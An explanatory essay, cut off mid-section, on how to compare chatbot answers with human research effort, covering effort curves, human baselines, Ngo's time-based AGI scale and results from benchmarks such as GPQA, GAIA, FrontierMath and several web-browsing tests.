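# Do language models answer like an ordinary person who has done some research, and does their ability stop there?

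## What does it mean to say a chatbot answers like an ordinary person who has done some research?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which learn from large collections of text to generate replies. People ask them about tax rules, rashes, train tickets and the causes of the First World War, and most users eventually wonder how far to trust the replies.

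A common rule of thumb is that a chatbot answers about as well as an ordinary person who has looked something up. The rule is useful because it discourages people from either treating the reply as a specialist's opinion or dismissing it. But nobody can test it without specifying which person, how much time they have, which tools they can use, and what counts as a good answer.

### The four unstated conditions

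An ordinary person here means someone with no special training in the subject of the question. If the question is which laboratory results point to methanol poisoning, a specialist, such as a toxicologist, already knows the answer. A skilled generalist is a highly educated person working outside their own field, such as a historian with a doctorate, who can probably work out the answer from a medical reference. An ordinary person may stop at the first page that looks official.

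Users switch between these standards without noticing. The newsletter Understanding AI reported reactions to deep research, an OpenAI tool that browses the web for some minutes and writes a report with citations. A mechanical engineer got 4,000 words on building a hydrogen electrolysis plant and estimated that an experienced professional would need a week to write something as good. A schoolteacher applied a very different standard when she called her 12,000-word report on advisory programmes for middle schools better than she would expect from an entry-level employee.

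A person's effort level on a question combines time, care and the use of sources. Someone who glances at a phone for two minutes and someone who spends an afternoon comparing documents have both "looked it up", but with different levels of effort. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test as the model, under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, requires anyone who includes a human baseline to state at least how long the people had and what resources they could use. This is because testers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models, by giving them too little time, poor tools or no reason to try.

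The tools this person may use have become harder to specify. A few years ago, "looking something up" meant using a search engine or a book. Now it may well mean asking a chatbot, which would make the comparison circular, since the person's answer would also come from a chatbot.

Even experts disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) had ten experts, in fields from quantum information to ballroom dancing, write ten questions each and grade the answers of two early chatbots, ChatGPT and YouChat, from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness. Accuracy was uneven, with 111 of the 200 answers in the top two grades and 38 in the bottom two, and most answers gave no source. The experts' comments showed that they had quite different ideas of accuracy. When the opera expert asked whether Maria Callas was American,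 ChatGPT answered no, while noting that she was born in New York, and got a 1. YouChat answered yes and got a 2. A neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article neither she nor the researchers could find. Someone who thinks a good answer needs a real source would not call that a good answer.

*TasteVal* (2026), a recent test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, specifies all four conditions. Its human baseline comes from 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks. They were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, then worked under fixed limits on time and computing power. All of them used the same AI coding assistant to run their experiments, but they could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline.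 This sets the standard well above "a typical expert on a typical day".

### The effort curve

With the group of people, their tools and the marking scheme fixed, we can plot answer quality against time spent. This gives an effort curve, H(t), which is the average mark the group reaches after t minutes. If a chatbot's answer earns the mark q, it is equivalent to t minutes of human work, where H(t) = q.

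An invented example shows why one chatbot can have several such values. Ordinary people with a search engine, but no chatbot, answer two questions, and a grader marks their answers out of 100. Question A is whether a certain rail pass covers a certain overnight ferry. Question B is how five countries treat a flat left to an unmarried partner.

| Time spent | Average mark, question A | Average mark, question B |
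|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 45 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 75 | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 35 |
| 1 hour | 94 | 50 |
| 3 hours | 95 | 70 |
| 8 hours | 95 | 80 |
| *Chatbot's answer* | *75* | *70* |

The chatbot's answer to question A is as good as one a person would write after ten minutes of work, and its answer to question B is as good as one that would take three hours. Its answer to B gets a lower mark but replaces eighteen times as much human work, because people's marks rise so slowly with time spent on B.

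This kind of statement is also sensitive to the grading and to the person used for comparison. If a more generous grader gave the chatbot five extra marks on each question, a straight line between the table's rows would put it at about 17 minutes on A and five and a half hours on B. If it scored 85 on B, no time in the table would match it. A lawyer who handles cross-border inheritance might reach 70 on B in twenty minutes, so the same answer would match three hours of an ordinary person's work or twenty minutes of the lawyer's.

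Real systems show a similar unevenness. In OpenAI's own tests, published with *Introducing deep research* (2025), the tool's success was less closely related to the estimated hours a task would take a person than to the task's estimated economic value. OpenAI concluded that what models find difficult differs from what people find time-consuming. This evidence is only suggestive because the hours were estimates. Whether AI outperforms people can also depend on the length of the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites a test of AI research engineering in which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) did better than people on two-hour tasks but worse on eight-hour ones.

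### What goes into a chatbot's answer

The comparison also needs to specify how the chatbot produces its answer, since the same product can reply quickly without looking anything up or spend half an hour on research.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. A program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The function's output depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them.

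In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a huge collection of text, predicting the next piece, and a procedure adjusts its weights when the prediction is off. Predicting well takes a lot of knowledge. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to produce the right number. To continue a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, it has to keep track of what each character believes. Pretraining gives a chatbot its breadth, so it can discuss subjects as different as ballroom dancing and methanol. It also leaves gaps, especially about events after the text was collected.

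Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. Some scores reflect what people prefer, which pushes the model towards replies that people like, though these aren't always right. Other scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code works. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train deep research on hard browsing tasks, and the model learned to plan a search and to backtrack when a line of enquiry failed.

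Web search also changes the answers. A model that can search and read pages before it replies can report last week's news and point to its sources, though search guarantees neither. Understanding AI noted that some users found recent events, such as Donald Trump's election, missing from their deep research reports. Search can also make a test unreliable. OpenAI discovered that the answers to GAIA, a public set of practical questions, had leaked widely onto the web, and had to block several sites to keep its tool from reading them.

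Test-time compute, the last of these, is the computation a model uses while answering a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answers at once says it is a sugar cube and confidently explains why that fits. A model that first writes out its reasoning lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rules out the ones that don't fit, and answers that it is a coffee bean.

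A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how much effort it puts into a question. At its launch, Deep research spent 5 to 30 minutes on a question and did better the more it browsed. On GAIA, it got 67% of the questions right with one attempt at each, and 73% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. A fair report of either score includes the number of attempts.

### From C student to research analyst

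People have compared chatbots to people since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the comparisons have changed quickly. In early 2023, one was to a confused C student. That comparison had some evidence behind it, because ChatGPT would have narrowly passed an introductory university physics course if it had been graded like a student.

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what salary Anthropic's model Claude would be worth as an employee. Amodei compared Claude to an intern in most areas, but said it might be better than anyone at the company in a few. He recalled that another podcast host had given the models of the day "a B or a B minus". He also said that within two or three years, someone might talk to a model for an hour or so and find it "basically like a generally well educated human".

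In February 2025 OpenAI announced that deep research could produce a report "at the level of a research analyst". A year later, in a second interview (*Dario Amodei*), Patel told Amodei that the 2023 forecast had come true. Patel found this oddly unsatisfying, having expected such a system to automate large parts of office work. Amodei said that models had progressed over those years from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, with computer code further along.

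These descriptions are not measurements. Most come from people who sell the product, and none identifies a group of people who did the same work under the same conditions. They also don't share a scale, since a C is a mark for coursework and an analyst is someone with a job. OpenAI warned in its announcement that deep research could invent facts, mistake rumour for authority and fail to convey how uncertain its answers were, all of which would matter to a manager hiring an analyst.

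Amodei's forecast did specify a test, an hour of conversation with the model, but that would mostly show how the model sounds. Peskoff and Stewart found that early chatbots were almost always coherent but accurate only some of the time, and pointed out that this makes it hard for a non-expert to tell good answers from bad ones. A model could therefore pass the hour-long test and still fall short on the work Patel had in mind.

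### Three meanings of "plateau"

The rule of thumb often comes with a prediction that chatbots will stay near this level. People call this a plateau, which can mean any of three things.

The simplest meaning of "stop there" is that ability stops growing, or nearly stops, at whatever level it has reached. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed a scenario like this for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, progress halts after 2025, perhaps because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, because computing power or investment runs short, or because no new methods are found. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose steeply from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons that had nothing to do with human abilities.

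The claim that models stop at a human level in particular is stronger, because it needs a reason for the limit to be there. When Patel asked in 2023 why models might stall short of human intelligence, Amodei suggested too little data, too little computing power, an unsuitable design, or a training goal that gives too little weight to the rare words that matter most. Any of these could stop a model well below an ordinary person's level or well above it. Amodei also observed that human ability varies widely and that models enter the human range at different times for different tasks. If so, models that stopped improving on all tasks at once would match an ordinary person on some questions, match a specialist on others, and fall below both on the rest.

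The remaining meaning concerns the test, which is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it can no longer show improvement. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 widely used tests of language models and found nearly half of them saturated. They call a test saturated only if the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are equally close but lower, they call it stagnation, which may end when a better kind of model arrives. A test isn't necessarily saturated when models match people, since they can all reach the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

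The invented questions show how easily the meanings can be confused. Suppose next year's chatbot and every later one score 95 on the rail pass question, the same score a careful person reaches after three hours. Question A has hardly any marks left to gain, so this plateau wouldn't show that chatbots stop improving at the human level. The same chatbots could be improving every year on the inheritance question, where eight hours of human work still leaves twenty marks unclaimed.

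## How can a chatbot be compared fairly with people who put in different amounts of effort?

An effort curve requires timing the people. The AI researcher Richard Ngo built a scale for AI systems on this idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people at nearly any mental work. Ngo thought a single yes-or-no threshold was becoming less useful as systems came closer to it. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. His examples of t range from one second to one year.

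| Time the experts have | Tasks on which the system must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Looking up facts, answering questions about a short text, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Reviewing scientific papers, negotiating business deals, developing new apps |
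| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

The list stops at a year because people can usually split longer projects, even a proof of Fermat's last theorem, into shorter ones. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. The rule of thumb about chatbots falls between one minute and one hour on the list, since looking up a fact is a one-minute task and writing a short article about it is a one-hour task.

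Only the people are timed. Ngo set aside how much computation the system uses because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

The framework reduces many effort curves to one number. Suppose the curves for experts on five tasks show that a system's answers are worth 2 minutes, 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 8 hours of expert work. The system beats experts who have 20 minutes on three of the five tasks, but beats experts who have an hour on only two, so it is a 20-minute AGI but not a 1-hour AGI. The cutoff is in effect the median, 30 minutes, which doesn't show the spread from 2 minutes to 8 hours. It also depends on which tasks the tester includes, and one reader of Ngo's post suggested that the framework needed a clear procedure for choosing them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long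 Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which also expresses ability in human time, but uses the time that skilled people take to finish a task.

Ngo chose experts because ordinary people have little experience with most tasks. Most people can't program, so a system that beats "most humans" at programming has mainly beaten people who can't do the task. An ordinary person's effort curve for a programming task stays near zero until they have learned some programming. A chatbot's program might therefore take a programmer an afternoon to match and an ordinary person three months, most of it spent learning to program.

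Most people who use the internet have searched for something, skimmed a page and decided whether to believe it, so their marks start rising within minutes of looking things up. An ordinary person is also a more useful comparison than an expert for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search for themselves, because the person deciding usually isn't an expert. But ordinary people vary a great deal. Ten people with no training in toxicology may include a librarian and someone who never reads past the first search result, whereas ten toxicologists have at least had similar training.

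### When should the clock start?

In a reply to Ngo's post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an expert's quick answer may rest on a lot of earlier thought. His example was the physicist Edward Witten, who had developed intuitions about string theory over many years and could use them to answer, in a second, many questions that were far beyond any AI system of the time.

Byrnes also gave an example from his own work. He had helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had spent a month or two working out how it would operate and how to estimate its performance. After that, if someone suggested a laser with a lower peak power, he could immediately list the good and bad effects and start on ways around the bad ones, even if nobody had raised the question before. Timing him from the moment he heard the question would give about a second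 and leave out the important work, which he had done in the previous months. A model couldn't have gained the same understanding in training, because there was nothing much like this device on the internet.

Ngo replied that the example could describe two tasks. If the task is to spend a month on new lidar research, then under the framework it already requires a 1-month AGI. If the task is to answer the questions this expert has been studying, the comparison is unfair, because the tester has picked questions that suit the expert. Ngo expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't.

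Byrnes answered that the tester needn't pick the questions. Anyone could ask the expert to pose a question that no AI could answer, and choosing a promising area to explore, he said, is itself an important human ability. Ngo pointed out that an AI could also pose a question that no person could answer in one second. Byrnes thought the time limit made that a cheat. Ngo considered the limit essential, because the framework compares what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

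Ngo's reply accounts for time correctly, because it counts the month as part of the task. But a tester who reports only that "experts had one minute" still leaves out their years of preparation, so two tests with the same time limit can be very different comparisons. Reporting preparation as well as working time, as *TasteVal* does, solves this.

The objection is much weaker when the comparison is with an ordinary person, who has no years of training to draw on. It still applies somewhat, because someone who has just spent two months finding a care home for a parent counts as an ordinary person on that subject, but timing how long they take to answer a question about it would leave out those two months.

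Byrnes also argued more broadly that what a person does during a month matters as much as how long the work takes. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person about a month, and he thought language models might soon manage it. But he thought they would never manage a month of original lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that models wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected them to master these tasks closer together in time than people would otherwise guess.

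OpenAI found that deep research's success on a task tracked the task's estimated economic value more closely than the estimated hours it would take a person, which fits Byrnes's point. A job can take a person all day because it needs a new idea or because it involves reading two hundred web pages, and the reading is much less of an obstacle for a machine. The finding doesn't make economic value a better measure of effort, though, because a task can be valuable for reasons unrelated to its difficulty.

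The evidence on whether models can build up understanding of something unfamiliar changed a good deal during 2026. The research group Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, repeatedly while taking notes. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found almost no sign of learning over as many as 30 playthroughs. All the models did far worse than an experienced player who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

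Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or about a week of learning. A game also has a rulebook, unlike a new sensor. Still, these results make Byrnes's "forever" harder to defend.

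### What testers should say about the people

Small changes in the conditions can decide whether people or models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models and 153 people questions about images. People got 67% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. With the same models and images, 13 of the 20 models beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people who could take their time.

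Most readers could not detect this. Kang and colleagues also examined 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. About half included no human baseline, more than a quarter gave a human score without saying how many people took part, and only one stated a time limit for the people.

People's scores depend on their tools as well as their time. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score was 99%. In Kang and colleagues' most favourable condition it was 61%, although guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests used different sets of questions and answer formats. But Kang and colleagues' participants also couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens.

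*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a reader needs to judge a baseline. Testers must state how many people took part, what qualified them, and what time and resources they had. For full credit, testers must also describe how they recruited and motivated participants, how much time participants actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are, and any important differences between the people's test and the model's.

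Distinguishing time available from time spent is especially important for an effort curve. In an invented example that accompanies the standard, experts have up to eight hours for the whole test, but the measure of their effort is the time they spend on each question, which averages seven and a half minutes and ranges from 2 to 25. The testers also pay the experts $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores, and ask them afterwards how hard they tried.

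STREAM's advice draws heavily on guidance by Wei and colleagues (2025) on running and reporting human baselines. STREAM cites this guidance on several faults, most of them basic. Developers claim that a model is "above human average" without saying what level of expertise they mean. Testers recruit too few people, or recruit them in a way that biases the result. Some save money by giving people a shortened test, then compare their score with a model's on the full test. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers work out in advance how many people they need to detect a difference of the size they care about.

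Good reporting lets readers see a comparison's faults, though it doesn't remove them. For the board game, Epoch AI recruited 15 people at $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and a 50% bonus for reaching 15. They had the same number of practice games as the models and nearly the same information. But they came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and the published results leave out two people who dropped out early. Friends and colleagues of people who design board-game tests may well be more patient with a rulebook than most people. Epoch AI's human average is a reasonable standard for people like them, but probably a high one for the public.

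### How much of a score is luck?

Suppose an ordinary person gets 15 of 30 questions right, a score of 50%. They would probably get a different score on another 30 questions of the same kind. If the person's true success rate is p, their score on n questions typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. With p = 0.5 and n = 30, the standard error is 0.091, or about 9 percentage points.

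A 95% interval can be found by keeping every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. For 15 right answers out of 30, these are the values for which

|0.5 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30).

The same result could easily have come from someone who would get anywhere from about 33% to 67% of all such questions right.

Suppose a chatbot gets 19 right on a similar set of 30, which is 63% against the person's 50%. If the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. With 300 questions each, the person's interval would shrink to between 44% and 56%, and a 13-point gap would be hard to explain by luck.

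Asking more questions improves the estimate only for that one person. Ordinary people differ, so a tester also has to sample enough of them. Suppose ten people answer 30 questions each and average 50%. If people's true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, a modest spread for the general public, the average is uncertain by about 11 points either way. Calculating the uncertainty as if each of the 300 answers came from a different person would give only about 6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only ten people, so lengthening the test would barely help.

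### Which human score counts?

Even a contest with carefully chosen people and clear rules can produce several human scores. In 2025 Epoch AI set out to find how well people do on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Its *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT with about forty people, who were either specialists or students with an exceptional record in mathematics. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not consult generative AI or anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

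The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, one of the strongest models on the test at the time, solved 5 (22%). That is slightly more than the average team, but clearly fewer than the 8 (35%) that at least one team solved.

The teams' average score underrates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it favors people, because they get up to eight attempts while the model had one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score for the contest is between 20% and 30%.

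If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight together would have solved about 81% of the problems. They actually solved 35%, so they mostly solved the same problems and got stuck on the same ones. Eight more teams might therefore have added little, and more time or different specialists might have added more.

Ngo extended his framework to (t, n)-AGI, a system that beats any group of n people who work together for time t. The average FrontierMath score describes groups of four or five people with four and a half hours. The combined score doesn't describe such a group, because the forty people didn't all work together.

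The contest had a different mix of difficulty levels from FrontierMath as a whole. To estimate scores for the full collection, Epoch AI weighted each level by its share of that collection, which changed the scores again.

| | Contest problems | Adjusted to the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 30% |
| Any of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 37% |

The last row suggests that the adjustment doesn't work very well. When Epoch AI ran the model on the full collection, it scored 19%, about half the adjusted figure. The easier contest problems may have been unusually easy for their level, in which case the adjusted human scores are too high as well. Epoch AI still gave 30% to 50% as its best estimate of the human baseline, but called it ambiguous. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in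 the collection, which is another reason for caution.

The small number of problems and the short time limit weaken the result further. The method used for 15 out of 30 gives the model's 5 out of 23 a 95% interval from about 10% to 42%, which includes both human scores. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. That is under 12 minutes of team time per problem, or less than an hour of one member's time if the members split up, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The contest measured what strong mathematicians can do quickly, and Epoch AI thought that more time might have raised their scores substantially.

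### When the people secretly use a chatbot

The competition at MIT took place in person. Most testers can't afford that, so they recruit people through websites that pay them to complete tasks at home, where nobody can see whether they are asking a chatbot.

Many online participants probably use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online participants, 44 had noticed participants using language models. This may well be an undercount, since the most experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed. The paper also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a popular recruitment site, admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they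 had used generative AI to fill in some of the survey themselves.

The effect on a baseline is easy to calculate. Let h be the average score of people working without a chatbot, m the chatbot's score, and c the share of participants who simply hand in the chatbot's answers. The tester then measures

(1 − c) × h + c × m.

If people score 50 without help, the chatbot scores 80, and 34% of participants copy from it, the measured human baseline is about 60, and the chatbot's lead shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the chatbot is worse than people, copying lowers the baseline and shrinks people's lead by the same proportion. Chatbots will therefore tend to appear about as good as ordinary people in a badly supervised test, whether or not they are.

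Participants who paste in a chatbot's answer also distort the effort curve, because they can get in a minute the mark that an honest participant reaches after an hour. This makes marks at short times look too high, so the chatbot's answer seems to replace much less human work than it does.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell people's own written answers from AI-assisted ones, so testers can't reliably remove the AI-assisted answers afterwards. Researchers who noticed AI use did so mostly from a suspicious writing style or an unusually fast finish. A participant who rewrites the chatbot's answer and waits ten minutes will pass both checks, while an honest participant who writes fluently and works quickly may fail them. Excluding the honest participant's answers could lower the human baseline. Warnings and blocks on copying and pasting discourage some people,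 but anyone with a phone can get around them.

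## How do chatbots compare with people given minutes or hours to search the web?

Two older tests let people search the web, with opposite results. On GPQA, half an hour of searching barely helped highly skilled people answer questions outside their field. On GAIA, a set of practical questions that OpenAI later used to test deep research, people nearly always succeeded within about ten minutes, while GPT-4 with web tools got only 15% right.

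### What GPQA and GAIA measured

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that searching the web would be little help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Skilled generalists got 34% right, although they spent an average of more than half an hour on the web. Specialists with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, got 65%.

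Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If the generalists knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.34,

which makes k about 12%. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists. People can also rule out an option or two, so this is only a rough guide, but half an hour of research was worth about one known answer in eight. The generalists' effort curve had hardly begun to rise.

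Models have since overtaken both groups. They are usually tested on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions selected to favour those that specialists answered correctly and most generalists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when GPQA came out. According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.1% by June 2026, compared with 81.3% for specialists on the same subset. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Diamond using scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for generalists, but those figures are for the full set. Comparing a model's Diamond score with that 65% overstates its lead over specialists by about 16 points. Scores on Diamond can't rise much further because perhaps 8% of its questions are faulty.

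*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, uses questions meant to be simple but tedious for a person. An easy one asks how many patients actually enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. The person who wrote it needed eight minutes to find the answer. A hard one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts and ends with the number of minutes a third astronaut spent in space.

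The table shows the 2023 results alongside the top entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, which is from a system that combines several models.

| Level | People | Average time people took | GPT-4 with web tools, 2023 | Leading system, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 93.9% | 7 minutes | 30.3% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 11 minutes | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| 3 (hardest) | 87.3% | 18 minutes | 0% | 87.8% |

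Mialon and colleagues also typed each question into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results gave away the answer. This worked for 7.4% of the Level 1 questions and for none of the others. The success rate for looking up an answer can therefore be 7% or 94%, depending on whether the person stops at the first page or continues for seven minutes.

The human scores are somewhat inflated. Two new people answered each question, and Mialon and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of them agreed with its author. The human score therefore couldn't fall below 50%, however hard the questions were. The overall score of 92% means that one of the two people answered wrongly on about 16% of the questions. These people were also better educated than the public, with about four in ten holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

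The leading system's score also needs caution, because it covers only the questions whose answers are secret, while the human score covers the whole set. The entry is labelled version 22, so its developers may have had many attempts at the same questions. But a rise from 15% to 93% in under three years is far too large for these details to explain. On questions of this kind, the best systems now do about as well as educated people who spend 7 to 18 minutes searching.

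A model's score can also depend heavily on the software that passes its search requests to the web and returns the results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 64% of GAIA's public questions right with one such program and 37% with another. The higher score also came from a setting that lets the model reason for longer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% with both programs.

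### Questions that people rarely solve in half an hour

By 2026, testers needed harder searches. Many of their tests follow BrowseComp, an English-language set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a Korean version with 400 questions. One asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection. The only clue to the poet's identity is that question 29 in a 2018 mock exam was about one of their works.

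Korean speakers wrote 300 of the questions, each with at least four steps or conditions. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, wrote the other 100 from Korean web pages. Lee and colleagues drew 30 questions at random from each set and divided the 60 among four native Korean speakers. Each question went to one person, who had 30 minutes to answer it and could use any search engine but no chatbot. GPT-5.5 answered the same questions using at most ten searches per question.

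| Result | People, 30 minutes | GPT-5.5, ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Right, human-written questions | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Right, AI-written questions | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Right, all questions | 9 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Wrong answer | 7 | 24 |
| No answer | 44 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly three times as many questions as the people did. By this measure, a person would need more than 30 minutes of searching per question to match it. How much more is unknown, because most people were still searching when their time ran out, leaving 44 questions unanswered after 30 minutes each.

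People and GPT-5.5 had similar accuracy on the questions they answered. People answered 16 and got 9 right (56%), while GPT-5.5 answered 50 and got 26 right (52%). Sixteen answers are too few to estimate the human rate precisely (it could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters), but there is no sign that GPT-5.5's answers were more likely to be right than a person's. GPT-5.5 found more right answers largely because it answered five questions in six, while people answered about one in four.

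Whether that is an advantage depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and no answer scores nothing. Then

people score 9 − 7c, and GPT-5.5 scores 26 − 24c.

The two are equal when c = 1. The user is better off with GPT-5.5 if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, as when someone trying to remember a song's name loses a minute on a wrong title. Someone who needs the deadline for appealing a visa refusal could lose the appeal because of a wrong date, and would do better with a helper who admits to not having found the deadline.

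A user who can easily check each answer can discard the wrong ones and keep 26 right answers from GPT-5.5, compared with only 9 from the people. Such checking is realistic for many of these questions, which were designed to be easy to verify once someone has the right evidence. A user who can't check the answers gets little help from GPT-5.5's stated confidence, which differed from its actual success rate by an average of 32 percentage points on the 300 human-written questions.

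A person who gives no answer still warns the user that the question is hard. GPT-5.5 gave that warning on only 10 of the 34 questions it failed. People might have guessed more often if told to, so some of this difference could come from the instructions rather than ability.

### An hour of searching, and different successes

On another very hard test, *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), people did much better when they had more time. The test has 423 questions in 13 languages, and nearly two-thirds of them require a video, map, scanned book or other source besides plain text. One German question starts with a video of a truck-driving game, in which the player notices that the game's designers got a pavement wrong. The solver has to find the real street, identify a bank a few metres back along it, and look up which of the bank's divisions had the second-highest operating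 profit in a 2010 report.

Native speakers attempted 30 of the questions, ten each in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They could browse freely but not use a chatbot, and they could give up after an hour. They solved 15, with a median time of about 55 minutes. A few very long searches, mostly in Thai, raised the mean to 90 minutes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best performer on the full test, solved 13 of the same 30 questions and took about 18 minutes per question across the full test.

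These people gave up on only four questions and were right on 15 of the 26 they answered, or 58%. That is almost the same rate as the Korean speakers', even though these people searched for longer. Even after people spend an hour on a very hard search, their answers can be wrong nearly half the time.

The scores of 15 and 13 suggest that Gemini and the people were about equally good, but they often succeeded on different questions. Both solved 8. People alone solved another 7, Gemini alone solved another 5, and nobody solved the remaining 10. If people's success had no connection at all with Gemini's, we would expect both to solve

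30 × (15/30) × (13/30) = 6.5 questions.

Gemini solved 8 of the 15 questions that people solved and 5 of the 15 that they didn't, so a question's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for Gemini.

The results by language show the same thing. People solved six of the ten Indonesian questions, and did so fairly quickly, but Gemini solved only three. People solved six of the Vietnamese questions and Gemini solved seven. Both solved three of the Thai questions, which took people the longest.

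Some of this may be due to differences between individuals rather than between people and machines. Only one person tried each question, and Aji and colleagues point out that people search in different ways. Two Indonesian speakers might also have solved different questions. Settling this would require several people to attempt the same questions.

As a rough comparison, Gemini solved 134 of the full 423 questions using its built-in search, and four other models solved another 45, an increase of a third. In the smaller sample, Gemini solved 13 questions and people solved another 7, an increase of more than half. The numbers are small, but people seem to contribute something that another model doesn't. Part of it may be skill with visual evidence, since questions involving graphs and images were especially likely to go unsolved by all five models.

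A person and a model working separately could have found 20 of the 30 answers between them. But when they disagreed, someone would still have had to work out which was right.

### Twelve minutes on a long list

Many searches require a list of facts instead of one. *VeriWeb* (2025), a test by the VeriGUI Team, contains 302 such tasks. One asks which of a group of banks listed in Hong Kong improved most on a measure of profit from lending, and then for its stock code, its growth and the name of its chairman. A task's completion rate is roughly the share of the required facts that the answer gets right. (Judging a whole written report is a different and harder problem.)

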